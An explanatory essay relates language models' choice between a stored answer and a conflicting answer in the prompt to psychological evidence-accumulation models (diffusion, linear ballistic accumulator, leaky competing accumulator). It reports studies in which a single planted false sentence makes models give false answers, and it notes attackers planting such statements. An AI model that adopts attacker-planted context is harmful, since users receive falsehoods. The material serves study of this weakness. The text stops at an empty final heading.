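# Modeling language model answer selection as competing evidence accumulators

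## How a language model arrives at an answer, and what it means for context to override it

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one small piece at a time. People who ask it questions often put other material before the question, such as a retrieved document, a calculator's output, or their own opinion. That material can contradict the answer the model would give without it. Psychologists explain choices with evidence accumulation models, in which support for each option builds up over time until one option has enough to be chosen. The same mathematics might describe how a language model settles between two answers. If it does, developers might also be able to use it to predict when text in the prompt will displace the answer they were relying on.

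Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Illinois, and it answers Springfield. They then paste in a passage that gives the capital as Chicago and ask again. The model may repeat Springfield or switch to Chicago. The Illinois question comes from *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, for which Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) assembled 62 questions about the capitals of countries and US states. In 42 of them, they paired the capital with the most populous city because they reasoned that a famous city comes to mind easily and competes with the right answer. Chicago therefore competes with Springfield to some extent even before a passage mentions it.

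Hu and colleagues asked questions without a contradicting passage. Separate research on what are called knowledge conflicts adds one. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models prompts that state, for example, that the capital of Poland is London and then ask for the capital of Poland. The outcome depended heavily on wording, and in the most extreme cases, rephrasing only the question changed the share of memorized answers by 80 percentage points or more.

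### Stored answer, context answer and override

A model's stored answer is the one it gives when the prompt contains no passage, tool report or hint about the answer. *That's Deprecated!* (2025), a study of models that write code, likewise defines it as the model's response to the question in isolation. The usual technical name is parametric knowledge, because training leaves it in the model's parameters, the numbers that make up the network. A stored answer can be false, so if a weak model answers Chicago when given only the question, Chicago is its stored answer.

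The context answer is the competing answer supported by something in the prompt, such as a passage, a tool report, a user's statement or a set of examples. An override occurs when the model gives the context answer instead of its stored answer. A model can also give neither answer, by hedging or naming some other city, and *That's Deprecated!* puts such responses in a separate category.

Context can override a model's stored answer only if the model has one. Fouilhé and colleagues found that small models given a false statement about who wrote a book almost never named the true author. But the GPT-2 models and the Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name the author without the false statement either, so their errors don't show that the prompt overrode a stored answer. For capitals, models above roughly 1.4 billion parameters had recall of at least 85 percent without a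 conflicting statement, so the stored answer does compete with the one in the prompt.

An override is a success when the context corrects the model and a failure when the context is false. Fouilhé and colleagues illustrate the useful kind with football: a model whose training ended before the 2026 World Cup final would name Argentina as world champions, but it should answer Spain if the prompt reports that Spain won. It should not accept a false statement that an attacker has planted in the prompt. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, therefore measure how often a model adopts a correct proposal separately from how often it adopts an incorrect one. Both rates matter because a model that ignored every proposal would never adopt an incorrect one, but it would also never benefit from a correct one. In their leading example, a model has to work out 4 ×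 28 + 15, which is 127, while a calculator reports 137. The reported answer has the correct last digit, so a quick check of that digit would not expose the error.

Whether an override counts as a success also depends on the task. If a passage says that Chicago is the capital of Illinois, then "Chicago" is the correct answer to "What is the capital of Illinois according to this passage?", even though the passage is wrong. *Task Matters* (2025) found that the same contextual information helped or harmed performance depending on whether the task called for the passage or for the model's own knowledge. For questions about the world, success and failure are clear enough to distinguish in principle. Still, Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, describes the question of when context should overwrite a model's knowledge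 as under-explored.

Context often overrides a model's own answer when experimenters make the two conflict. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put 450 factual questions to five models, each question preceded by one confident false sentence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4 percent. If the conversation already contained the model's own earlier answer, the figures fell to 85.1 and 84.0 percent. Telling the model to rely on its own knowledge and not on the document had a far larger effect. In a smaller test with 100 questions, Claude then gave the false answer 7.6 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 6.1 percent, though DeepSeek V3 still did so 70.8 percent of the time.

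Without any document, GPT-5.5 answered only 62 percent of the questions correctly and Claude 52 percent, which means many of the overrides replaced one wrong answer with another. The conflicts were also artificial, and Augenstein reports that outright conflicts are rare in documents that real search systems retrieve. The override rates therefore measure what happens once a conflict arises, not how often users encounter one.

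### Layers and the running sum

Almost all current language models are transformers, a network design that processes text in tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, uses four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The moderate-sized model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector.

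Every layer contains two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions by reading from the vectors of earlier tokens and writing into the vector of a later one. This is how the word "Chicago" in a passage can influence the end of the question, where the answer has to appear. The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. Researchers have likened it to a memory in which certain input patterns retrieve associated content. If so, it could supply the link from Illinois to Springfield. The two blocks' roles probably overlap, however. Augenstein's group removed most feed-forward neurons from the part of the network it examined without changing the predictions much, and suspects that attention weights also hold factual knowledge.

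Neither block replaces the vector it works on. Each adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the resulting running vector, which they call the residual stream, as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all previous layers. At any one position, then:

final vector = token vector + all attention outputs + all feed-forward outputs

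A layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this. The terms of the sum also depend on one another, because each layer computes its output from the stream as earlier layers have left it. An early change can therefore alter everything that later layers contribute.

The plain sum no longer holds exactly in every model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of large Chinese models, describes a design with several parallel residual streams. At each layer, the network mixes the streams and then adds the layer's output. According to *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), which studies models of this newer design, most tools for looking inside transformers assume a single stream and do not apply directly.

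### Logits, probabilities and the log-odds margin

After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the last position of the prompt to give every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains the calculation. Each vocabulary token has a learned vector, and its logit is the dot product of that vector with the final state of the residual stream. Because the final state is a sum, the logit is also a sum. Each attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention block) and each feed-forward block adds a positive or negative amount to the score of "Springfield" and a separate amount to the score of "Chicago". The model rescales the final vector before scoring it, so the split into separate contributions is exact only if one treats the scaling factor as fixed.

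A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose only two tokens are possible, Springfield with a logit of 2 and Chicago with a logit of 1. Then e² is 7.39 and e¹ is 2.72, which add up to 10.11. Springfield's probability is 7.39/10.11, or 0.73, and Chicago's is 0.27.

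Both probabilities have the same denominator, so it cancels when one is divided by the other. The ratio is e²/e¹ = e, and its natural logarithm is 1, exactly the difference between the two logits:

log (P(Springfield) / P(Chicago)) = logit(Springfield) − logit(Chicago) = 2 − 1 = 1

This quantity is the log-odds margin, which is convenient because other tokens' logits don't affect it. Adding a third city with a logit of 0 would lower the probabilities to 0.67 and 0.24 but leave the margin at 1. A margin of zero means the two answers are equally likely, and a negative margin here means Chicago is more likely.

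The margin equals a difference of logits when each answer is a single token. Longer answers can be compared in different ways. Hu and colleagues compare only the first tokens of the two cities. Fouilhé and colleagues let the model write up to ten tokens and look for either city in the output, and they check this against the probability of each complete name. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the name's successive tokens, and the margin is the logarithm of the ratio of the two names' probabilities.

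The model still has to pick a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so a margin of 1 yields Springfield every time. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same margin yields Chicago in about 27 draws out of 100. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares sampling to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces of different lengths. A setting called temperature divides all logits, and so the margin, by a constant before softmax. At a temperature of 0.5 the margin becomes 2 and Springfield's probability rises to 0.88; as the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. The draw uses a pseudo-random number generator. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that a run repeats exactly if the generator's state, the model, the prompt, the decoding procedure and the numerical environment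 are all fixed. Users of a commercial service rarely control the numerical environment, and the way a server batches requests can shift the probabilities slightly.

The margin can be used to measure how far evidence moves a model toward an override. Kawada and Kellis write the margin after the evidence as the margin before it plus a shift. If Springfield leads Chicago by 3 when the prompt contains only the question, then under greedy decoding the passage produces an override if it moves the margin by more than 3 toward Chicago and no third answer scores highest. A passage that moves it by 2.5 leaves the answer unchanged, although Chicago's odds relative to Springfield's have risen about twelvefold. The equation is true by definition, so explaining overrides also requires a theory of what determines the size of the shift.

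### Why accumulation looks like a good description

On its face, this process closely resembles the psychological models, since layers add to a running sum and answers compete for the highest score. The log-odds margin resembles the single running total of a diffusion model, which tracks the evidence for one option against another. Separate logits for Springfield and Chicago resemble a race model, which keeps a total for each option. *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (2024) describes the transformer as repeatedly adding a layer's output to the current state, refining the prediction as it goes. Researchers can observe something like this with the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to an intermediate layer.

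The architecture guarantees this running sum, however, whatever the network is doing. One late layer could supply nearly the whole margin between Springfield and Chicago in a single step, and the logits would still be sums of contributions. Whether an accumulator model describes the process well therefore depends on whether support for the competing answers builds up across layers, or across successive pieces of a prompt, in the way the model requires.

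An accumulator model should also be tested on whether it predicts overrides better than simpler measures do. Some of these are easy to obtain, such as the margin before the passage is added or how famous the fact is. Jeripity Venkata measured fame by Wikipedia page views in the experiment where each model had already given its own answer. Each one-unit increase in the logarithm of page views lowered the odds that a model would adopt the false answer by 31 to 40 percent. An accumulator model should fit past results well simply because it has several adjustable parameters, so a fair comparison requires prompts that weren't used to fit it.

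## The diffusion model of two-choice decisions

The diffusion model, often called the drift diffusion model, is the best-known accumulator model in psychology. It treats a quick choice between two options as a noisy running total of evidence that moves up and down until it reaches one of two thresholds. *The Drift Diffusion Model* (Krajbich, 2026) compares the process to a tug-of-war. *Divide-and-conquer* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 10,000 academic works that mention the model in their titles or abstracts.

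The diffusion model began as an account of memory. *A Theory of Memory Retrieval* (Ratcliff, 1978) addressed experiments in which people studied a list of words and then judged whether a test word came from it. Ratcliff proposed that the test word makes contact with many memories at once, much as a ringing tuning fork sets off others of similar pitch. Each memory has a counter that goes up when a feature of the test word matches and down when one doesn't. The person says "yes" as soon as any counter reaches its upper threshold, but says "no" only when every counter has reached its lower one. The version used today keeps a single total for the whole decision.

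### The equation and its parameters

In continuous time, the running total x changes according to

dx = v dt + s dW

Here dx is the change in x over a very short time dt. The drift v is the average rate at which evidence builds up. The term dW is a random step with mean zero and variance dt, and s sets the size of this noise. Without thresholds, the total after time t would average vt above its starting point, with a standard deviation of s√t, as Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006) show in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*. Accumulating evidence therefore helps, because in four times the time, the drift carries the total four times as far while the spread due to noise only doubles.

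Accumulation begins at a starting point x0 and stops at a threshold, either +a or −a. (Ratcliff's papers place the thresholds at 0 and a and call the starting point z.) The observed response time also includes a non-decision time for taking in the stimulus and making the response. The unit of evidence is arbitrary, because doubling v, s, a and x0 together changes none of the predictions. Researchers therefore usually fix one of them, commonly by setting s to 1.

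Suppose a person remembers that the capital of Illinois is Springfield and then reads a passage naming Chicago as the capital. The upper threshold stands for Chicago and the lower one for Springfield. A starting point below zero represents a leaning toward Springfield, and a positive drift means the evidence favors Chicago.

The probability of reaching the upper threshold first follows from a short argument. With s = 1, the average of exp(−2vx) over many repetitions of the decision stays constant, because the noise raises it exactly as fast as the drift lowers it. It begins at exp(−2vx0). At the end, it is a mixture of exp(−2va), from the decisions that finish at the top, and exp(2va), from those that finish at the bottom. Setting the two averages equal and solving for the share that finishes at the top gives

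P(+) = [1 − exp(−2v(x0 + a))] / [1 − exp(−4va)]

When a = 1 and x0 = −0.5, the starting point is a quarter of the way from the lower threshold to the upper one. If the passage had no influence, v would be zero, and the formula approaches 0.25 as v approaches zero. With v = 0.5, the probability of answering Chicago is 0.3935/0.8647, or 0.46. With v = 1 it is 0.64, so strong enough evidence overcomes the initial leaning. A person who started at zero would answer Chicago with a probability of 0.73 even with v = 0.5.

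### Effects on accuracy and response times

A higher drift makes decisions faster and more accurate. Wider thresholds make them slower but more accurate, because the noise has more time to average out. With x0 = 0 and v = 0.5, moving the thresholds from ±1 to ±2 raises the probability of reaching the upper one from 0.73 to 0.88 and the average decision time from 0.92 to 3.05 units. Non-decision time delays every response but does not affect which option is chosen.

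Drift and thresholds also affect the spread of response times differently. In most experiments, response times are skewed, with many fairly quick responses and a long tail of slow ones. Researchers summarize them by quantiles. The 0.1 quantile is the time by which the fastest tenth of responses have occurred, and the 0.9 quantile marks the start of the slowest tenth. *The Diffusion Decision Model* (Ratcliff and McKoon, 2008) reports that a change in drift typically moves the 0.9 quantile about four times as far as the 0.1 quantile, while a change in the thresholds moves it only about twice as far.

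Ratcliff and McKoon tested these predictions on students who judged whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right. In the first experiment, between 5 and 50 percent of the dots moved together while the rest jumped at random. Accuracy ranged from 58 percent on the hardest displays to 94 percent on the easiest, and mean response times from about 660 to 550 milliseconds. As the task got harder, the slowest responses slowed by up to 300 milliseconds and the fastest by less than 40. The model reproduced these results with only the drift varying between difficulty levels. It estimated non-decision time at 418 milliseconds, so on this account the decision took up about a third of a typical response.

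In the second experiment, the students tried to be fast in some blocks of trials and accurate in others. Accuracy differed by at most 6 percentage points between the two kinds of block, but median response times differed by 120 to 200 milliseconds, so an analysis of accuracy alone would have missed most of the effect. The model explained the difference with thresholds that were about 40 percent further apart in the accuracy blocks.

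If the starting point lies midway between the thresholds, the equation as it stands predicts that errors take exactly as long as correct responses, which almost never happens. Errors tend to be slower than correct responses when the task is hard or people are being careful, and faster when the task is easy or people are in a hurry.

Ratcliff accounted for slow errors by letting drift vary from trial to trial. Ratcliff and McKoon illustrate the effect with two drifts. Responses take 400 milliseconds and are wrong 5 percent of the time with the stronger drift, compared with 600 milliseconds and 20 percent with the weaker one. For each drift, errors are as fast as correct responses. But if the two drifts are equally common, most errors come from the weaker one, so errors average 560 milliseconds and correct responses about 490.

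Fast errors arise in a similar way if the starting point varies. On trials that start near the wrong threshold, errors are both more likely and faster. With both kinds of variability, the model can fit experiments in which errors are slow in some conditions and fast in others. This adds two parameters, which Ratcliff and McKoon acknowledge are estimated less precisely than the main ones.

Brain recordings also give the model some support. Krajbich notes that in monkeys performing the moving-dots task, activity in certain neurons that control eye movements rose faster when more dots moved together, and it reached about the same level just before each decision. However, Ratcliff and McKoon recommend the model only for single-stage decisions with average response times below about 1 to 1.5 seconds. Ratcliff and Rouder (1998) suggest in *Modeling Response Times for Two-Choice Decisions* that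 when people take much longer, they have probably made several attempts at the decision.

### The running total as a likelihood ratio

The diffusion model is also the continuous form of the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald and George Barnard developed independently during the Second World War to decide between two hypotheses as observations come in. After each observation, the tester divides its probability under one hypothesis by its probability under the other, adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running sum, and stops once the sum crosses an upper or lower threshold. No other procedure with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

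Suppose someone draws balls, with replacement, from a bag in which either 60 or 40 percent are red. Each red ball adds log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, to the sum in favor of the mostly red bag, and each ball of another color subtracts the same amount. Being 95 percent sure requires odds of 19 to 1, whose logarithm is 2.94. If both bags were equally likely at first, red must lead by eight balls to reach that level.

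Prior odds enter by moving the start of the sum. Howard, Luzardo and Tiganj (2018), in *Evidence accumulation in a Laplace domain decision space*, set out the relationship, which is Bayes' rule in logarithms:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + sum of the log-likelihood ratios

If bags that are mostly red are a third as common as the others, the sum starts at −1.10 and red needs a lead of ten. The equation has the same form as the one for a language model's log-odds margin, in which evidence adds a shift to an earlier margin. But the sum here has a definite meaning, because each term measures how much an observation should count.

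To translate this into the diffusion model, suppose that the drift is +v if one answer is right and −v if the other is. With s = 1, the log-likelihood ratio then equals 2v times the distance that x has moved. The best starting point follows directly:

x0 = log(prior odds) / 2v

At v = 0.5, x is the log-odds that the answer is Chicago. The starting point of −0.5 in the Illinois example therefore corresponds to a prior probability of 0.38 for Chicago, and stopping at a threshold of 1 means stopping when 73 percent sure. Someone who began 75 percent sure of Springfield should start at −1.10. That is already past the lower threshold, so they should answer without reading the passage.

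People come fairly close to this rule in simple tasks. Bogacz and colleagues compared it with a formula that shifts the starting point half as far. In three earlier experiments, the estimated starting points were closer to the full shift, and the difference was statistically significant in one of the three.

In the formula, the right shift in starting point depends on v, so no single starting point suits every trial if difficulty varies unpredictably. The best policy then adjusts the drift as well. The test's guarantee also assumes independent observations and known probabilities under each hypothesis. Ten copies of one false sentence, for example, are not ten independent observations. Shvartsman, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Normative Theory of Decision Making From Multiple Stimuli* that the test can perform arbitrarily badly if an adversary chooses the evidence.

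### Telling a shifted starting point from a changed drift

A preference for Springfield could enter the model in two ways. The person might start closer to Springfield and then weigh the passage fairly, or might start neutral and discount the passage while reading it. The first is a starting-point bias and the second a drift bias. Either can produce the same share of Springfield answers, as these two cases show:

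| | P(Chicago), thresholds ±1 | Mean decision time for Chicago answers | Mean decision time for Springfield answers | P(Chicago), thresholds ±2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point −0.5, drift 0.5 | 0.46 | 1.17 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Starting point 0, drift −0.09 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 |

With thresholds at ±1, these two people can be told apart by their response times but not by their answers alone. The person with the starting-point bias takes less than half as long to answer Springfield as to answer Chicago, while the other person takes equally long for both. They also differ when they become more cautious. Doubling the thresholds makes the head start matter less, so the first person answers Chicago much more often. The second person perceives the evidence as slightly favoring Springfield, so accumulating more of it strengthens that preference.

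In real data, variability between trials also makes errors faster or slower, so experimenters look at the whole distribution of response times. A shifted starting point changes how far the total has to travel on every trial, so it substantially changes the fastest response times as well as the slowest. A drift bias mostly stretches or shortens the slow tail.

In Ratcliff and McKoon's third experiment, 17 students knew before each block that the dots would move in one direction on 75 percent of the displays. They were faster and more accurate when the dots moved in the more likely direction. Their fastest responses sped up by as much as 100 milliseconds and their slowest by 100 to 150 milliseconds, as a shifted starting point predicts. In the fitted model, the starting point was about a third of the way from the threshold for the more likely direction to the opposite threshold. Drift also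 shifted slightly, but this had little effect on the fit. The model missed some of the slowest errors, but there were few of these.

Prior information can affect the drift as well as the starting point. Both change when experimenters pay more for one correct answer than for the other, according to Ratcliff, Smith and colleagues (2016) in *Diffusion Decision Model*. They also note that some researchers attribute even the effect of unequal proportions to drift, but without checking what this implies for the distribution of response times. Averages can hide a poor fit to that distribution. In one data set that Ratcliff and colleagues discuss, a version of the model matched accuracy and median response times well but mispredicted the fastest and slowest responses by several hundred milliseconds.

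### Base-rate neglect as a biased drift

The dots experiments set prior odds against a weak visual signal. Base-rate neglect, the tendency to ignore how common something is once a vivid description is available, is a closer parallel to a conflict between background knowledge and a passage. In a classic problem, someone picks a person at random from 995 lawyers and 5 engineers and describes them as "nerdy". Many people guess that the person is an engineer. The prior odds are 199 to 1 in favor of a lawyer, so this guess makes sense only if the word fits engineers more than 199 times as often as it fits lawyers.

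In *Computational Modeling of Heuristic and Base-rate Integration in Reasoning*, Beucler, Purcell and colleagues (2025) gave 151 people 240 quick problems of this kind. A typical problem might include 50 bodybuilders, 950 accountants and a description such as "muscular". They used language models to rate how strongly each description suggested one group over the other, and varied this strength independently of the group sizes. Participants rated their confidence after each choice. About 54 percent of them relied mainly on the stereotype, 17 percent relied mainly on the base rate, and 28 percent used both in a more balanced way.

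The fitted model put both kinds of information into the drift:

drift = (stereotype weight × stereotype strength) + (base-rate weight × base-rate strength)

Each person has their own weights. In preliminary results, the model reproduced the main patterns in choices, confidence and response times. The model treats the base rate differently from the sequential test, in which prior odds set the starting point. This is reasonable because participants learn the group sizes from the problem itself and must process them along with the description. But the good fit alone does not rule out a model in which the base rate shifts the starting point.

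The two versions make different predictions about thinking longer. If someone gives the base rate almost no weight, the drift on a conflicting problem points to the wrong answer, and wider thresholds won't correct it. *Thinking in Vain* (2026), a later account of the same experiment, tests this prediction on individual data from other reasoning studies with 2,428 participants in total. Among highly biased people, longer thinking did not substantially increase error correction. This fits a drift bias better than a head start that further evidence would overcome. The evidence is indirect, though, because people who choose to think longer may differ from those who don't.

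### More than one source of information

A constant drift that is a weighted sum of both sources assumes that they act throughout the decision, but sometimes one arrives first. It therefore can't explain a reversal that Ratcliff and colleagues describe from studies in the 1980s. People judged statements such as "a bird is a robin" when a signal told them to respond. They mostly answered "true" if the signal came early, because birds and robins are closely associated, but "false" if it came later, because not every bird is a robin.

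Shvartsman and colleagues extend the diffusion model to two sources of evidence, a target and a context, which may appear at different times. Each has two possible values, and the decision maker updates the probabilities of all four combinations as noisy samples of both arrive. A rule assigns each combination to a response, and the decision depends on the log ratio of the two responses' total probabilities. Because the four probabilities add up to one, the extended model has to track three numbers, while the ordinary model tracks only one. If one source is already known or carries no information, the extended model generally reduces to the ordinary one.

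In this model, "context" either determines which response the target calls for or acts as a distraction, depending on the task, so the term covers more than a passage that supports a rival answer. In the flanker task, for example, people identify a symbol while neighboring symbols may suggest the wrong response. With a single set of parameters, the model reproduced the broad patterns of human behavior in several such tasks. But it assumes that samples from the target and the context are independent given their true values, and that the decision maker already knows the rule connecting target and context to a response.

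## Race models with one accumulator for each answer

A race model gives each answer its own accumulator, and the first one to reach a threshold determines the choice. It can include more than two answers, unlike the diffusion model, whose single total can only move toward one of two thresholds. For example, someone asked for the capital of Illinois might also consider Peoria, or decide to say "I don't know". Adding either answer to a race model requires one more accumulator. Running a separate diffusion process for every pair of answers would require three processes for three answers and 45 for ten.

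Separate accumulators also record how much evidence each answer has, which a single running total of the difference does not. Springfield leads Chicago by 1 unit whether the counts are 5 and 4 or 2 and 1, but in a race to a threshold of 5, only the first pair of counts produces a decision.

### The linear ballistic accumulator

Brown and Heathcote (2008), in *The simplest complete model of choice response time*, proposed a race model that psychologists now use widely, the linear ballistic accumulator. Each accumulator begins a decision with an amount of evidence k and rises in a straight line at drift d until it reaches the threshold b. It therefore finishes at

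time = (b − k) / d

As in the diffusion model, the observed response time includes a constant non-decision time. At the beginning of each decision, each accumulator gets a new random starting point and drift, and then accumulates evidence without noise. The starting point is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and an upper limit A. The drift comes from a normal distribution, with a separate mean for each answer and the same standard deviation for all.

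Suppose the threshold is 1. Springfield, the stored answer, starts at 0.4 with a drift of 0.8, so it reaches the threshold at time 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Chicago, the context answer, starts at 0.1, so it wins only if its drift exceeds 0.9/0.75 = 1.2, which is one and a half times Springfield's. If Chicago's drift averages 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.3, Chicago overrides Springfield in about 25 percent of decisions. A more convincing passage that raises the average to 1.4 increases this to about 75 percent. Peoria, which starts at zero, would need a drift above 1.33 to beat Springfield.

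A higher threshold makes the head start less important, as it does in the diffusion model. With a threshold of 2, Springfield finishes at time 1.6/0.8 = 2, and Chicago wins with any drift above 0.95, including the drift of 1.0 that loses at the lower threshold.

These examples hold most of the values fixed. In the full model, the probability density for answer i winning at time t is

fᵢ(t) × the product of [1 − Fⱼ(t)] over all rivals j

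Here fᵢ(t) is the density of answer i's finishing time, and Fⱼ(t) is the probability that rival j has finished by time t. Integrating over all times gives the probability of choosing answer i. Brown and Heathcote derived exact formulas for f and F that work for any number of answers. The normal distribution allows negative drifts, so in some simulated decisions no accumulator finishes. In Brown and Heathcote's fits to five experiments, this happened in at most 0.5 percent of trials.

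Like the diffusion model, this model produces fast errors through varying starting points and slow errors through varying drifts. Brown and Heathcote tested it on Ratcliff and Rouder's data from three people, who each judged patches as bright or dark about 8,000 times. The participants' errors were fast when the instructions stressed speed and slow when they stressed accuracy. In the fitted model, the threshold under speed instructions is at the top of the range of starting points, so an accumulator that starts there wins almost immediately. Under accuracy instructions, the threshold is well above that range, so starting points matter less. The model reproduced the reversal in all three people with the same number of parameters as the diffusion model.

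A system's choices and response times can therefore look as if they came from a noisy decision process even if all the randomness occurs before accumulation begins. But the model assumes that drift stays constant throughout the decision. Brown and Heathcote acknowledge that this assumption may fail when the evidence changes partway through, for example if someone starts to settle on Springfield and then reads a passage about Chicago.

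### Leak and inhibition

Brown and Heathcote arrived at their model by simplifying an earlier one, the leaky competing accumulator, which Usher and McClelland (2001), in *The time course of perceptual choice*, had proposed. It has noise during the decision, and it updates every accumulator at each small step of time:

change in Xᵢ = Iᵢ − λXᵢ − β × (sum of the rivals' totals) + noise

Xᵢ is the total for answer i, and Iᵢ is the new evidence for it. The leak λ and the inhibition β are usually between 0 and 1. If a total would fall below zero, the model sets it to zero, because the totals represent the firing rates of neurons, which cannot be negative.

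Leak makes early evidence fade. With λ at 0.2 and no inhibition, one unit of evidence shrinks to 0.8 after one step and to about 0.11 after ten. Under a steady input I, the total levels off at I/λ, where gain equals loss. An input of 0.1 per step would take the total to 0.5, so without noise it would never reach a threshold of 1.

Inhibition makes early leads persist, because the accumulator that is ahead holds back its rival more than the rival holds it back. With two answers, subtracting one equation from the other shows how leak and inhibition combine. As long as both totals stay above zero, the lead D of the first answer over the second follows

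change in D = (β − λ)D + (difference between the inputs) + noise

Suppose Springfield leads by 0.30, and from then on the input favors Chicago by 0.05 at every step. Without noise, Springfield's lead develops as follows:

| | At first | After 2 steps | After 4 steps | After 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak larger by 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.02 | −0.11 |
| Leak and inhibition equal | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
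| Inhibition larger by 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

In the last row, Springfield's lead grows even though all the new evidence favors Chicago. Any lead above 0.25 would grow, because inhibition then adds more than 0.05 per step. An early lead can also persist without inhibition if the leading accumulator reaches the threshold before the contrary evidence arrives. A finding that early evidence counts most therefore doesn't show whether inhibition or an early threshold crossing is responsible.

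If leak and inhibition are equal in the two-answer model, one accumulator's lead over the other is the sum over time of the differences between their inputs. The model then behaves like the diffusion model, except that its accumulators cannot fall below zero. If leak and inhibition are both zero, the accumulators race independently.

### Three ways for answers to compete

In an independent race, evidence for Chicago has no effect on Springfield's total, and Chicago can win only by reaching the threshold first. If the inputs compete, new evidence for Chicago reduces the input to Springfield's accumulator at that moment. If the accumulators compete, Chicago's total, including any head start, inhibits Springfield's accumulator.

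Teodorescu and Usher, in *Disentangling Decision Models*, compared five models that cover these possibilities:

- The independent race has no interaction between answers.
- The normalized race rescales the inputs so that they always have the same sum.
- Feed-forward inhibition subtracts the average of the rivals' inputs from each answer's own input.
- The max-minus-next model lets totals build up independently but stops only when the leader is far enough ahead of the runner-up.
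- The leaky competing accumulator has inhibition between the totals themselves.

The last two count as competition between accumulators, because the result depends on how the accumulated totals compare. With two answers, feed-forward inhibition and max-minus-next are practically equivalent to the diffusion model.

To distinguish between the models, Teodorescu and Usher strengthened the evidence for a wrong answer while leaving the evidence for the right one unchanged. In an independent race, this shortens the average decision time. Suppose the accumulator for Springfield takes 1.0 or 1.4 seconds to finish, equally often, and the one for Chicago always takes 1.5. Springfield always wins, and decisions take 1.2 seconds on average. If Chicago's time drops to 1.2 seconds, Chicago wins whenever Springfield takes 1.4, and the average falls to 1.1. Competition between the accumulators can reverse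 this effect, because a stronger rival also slows the leader.

In the first experiment, eight students chose the brightest of four gray patches whose brightness fluctuated. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the correct patch always averaged 0.4. The other three each averaged 0.2 in the easy condition. In the hard condition, one rose to 0.3 and the other two fell to 0.15, so their average stayed at 0.2. Accuracy dropped from 96 to 83 percent, and average response time rose from 1.11 to 1.21 seconds. Only the two models with competing accumulators predicted the slowdown. Feed-forward inhibition did not predict it because the rivals' average input had not changed, so the correct answer received as much net evidence as before while its strongest rival received more. A second version of the experiment with flickering lights gave a similar result.

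A model can also fail because researchers haven't found its best parameters. Teodorescu and Usher therefore fitted the independent race and feed-forward inhibition models to only two numbers, the difference in response time and the accuracy in the hard condition. Neither model could produce a slowdown, even with seven adjustable parameters for the independent race and six for feed-forward inhibition.

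In another experiment, an arrow pointed to one of two patches before they appeared and was right 75 percent of the time. After a misleading arrow, people took an average of 0.57 seconds to respond, compared with 0.55 after an arrow that pointed both ways, and accuracy fell from 91 to 84 percent. Models with competing accumulators predict this slowdown if the arrow raises only the starting point of the answer it indicates. Under the same assumption, the other three models predict faster responses. If the arrow also lowers the other answer's starting point, the independent race and feed-forward inhibition models predict a slowdown too, but they fitted the data less well.

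The final study tested whether people respond only to the relative strength of the two inputs. When both patches became 50 percent brighter a tenth of a second into the trial, average response time fell from 0.87 to 0.82 seconds. The normalized race predicts no change, because the ratio of the inputs stays the same. When only the wrong patch was brighter, responses slowed to 0.95 seconds.

The table summarizes what each model predicts for response time and what people did:

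| | Stronger rival among four | Head start for the wrong answer | Stronger rival among two | Both inputs stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent race | faster | faster | faster | faster |
| Normalized race | faster | faster | slower | no change |
| Feed-forward inhibition | faster | faster | slower | faster |
| Max-minus-next | slower | slower | slower | faster |
| Leaky competing accumulator | slower | slower | slower | faster |
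| People | slower | slower | slower | faster |

This is good evidence against independent races in these tasks, but weaker evidence against competing inputs. As Teodorescu and Usher point out, feed-forward inhibition could explain the first experiment if it subtracted the strongest rival's input instead of the average. The experiments also used very simple images and only six to ten people each. In some studies of eye movements, stronger rivals led to more errors without slowing responses, so the type of competition may depend on the task.

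In their two-choice fits, Brown and Heathcote made the two mean drifts add up to one, a convention that can hide the difference between these kinds of race. A passage that raised Chicago's drift would automatically lower Springfield's, so a race meant to be independent would behave like one with competing inputs. The convention is reasonable when evidence for one answer is necessarily evidence against the other, as when people judge whether a line is closer to vertical or horizontal. Otherwise, using it means assuming part of what an experiment on competition is meant to test.

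### Can these models fit any data?

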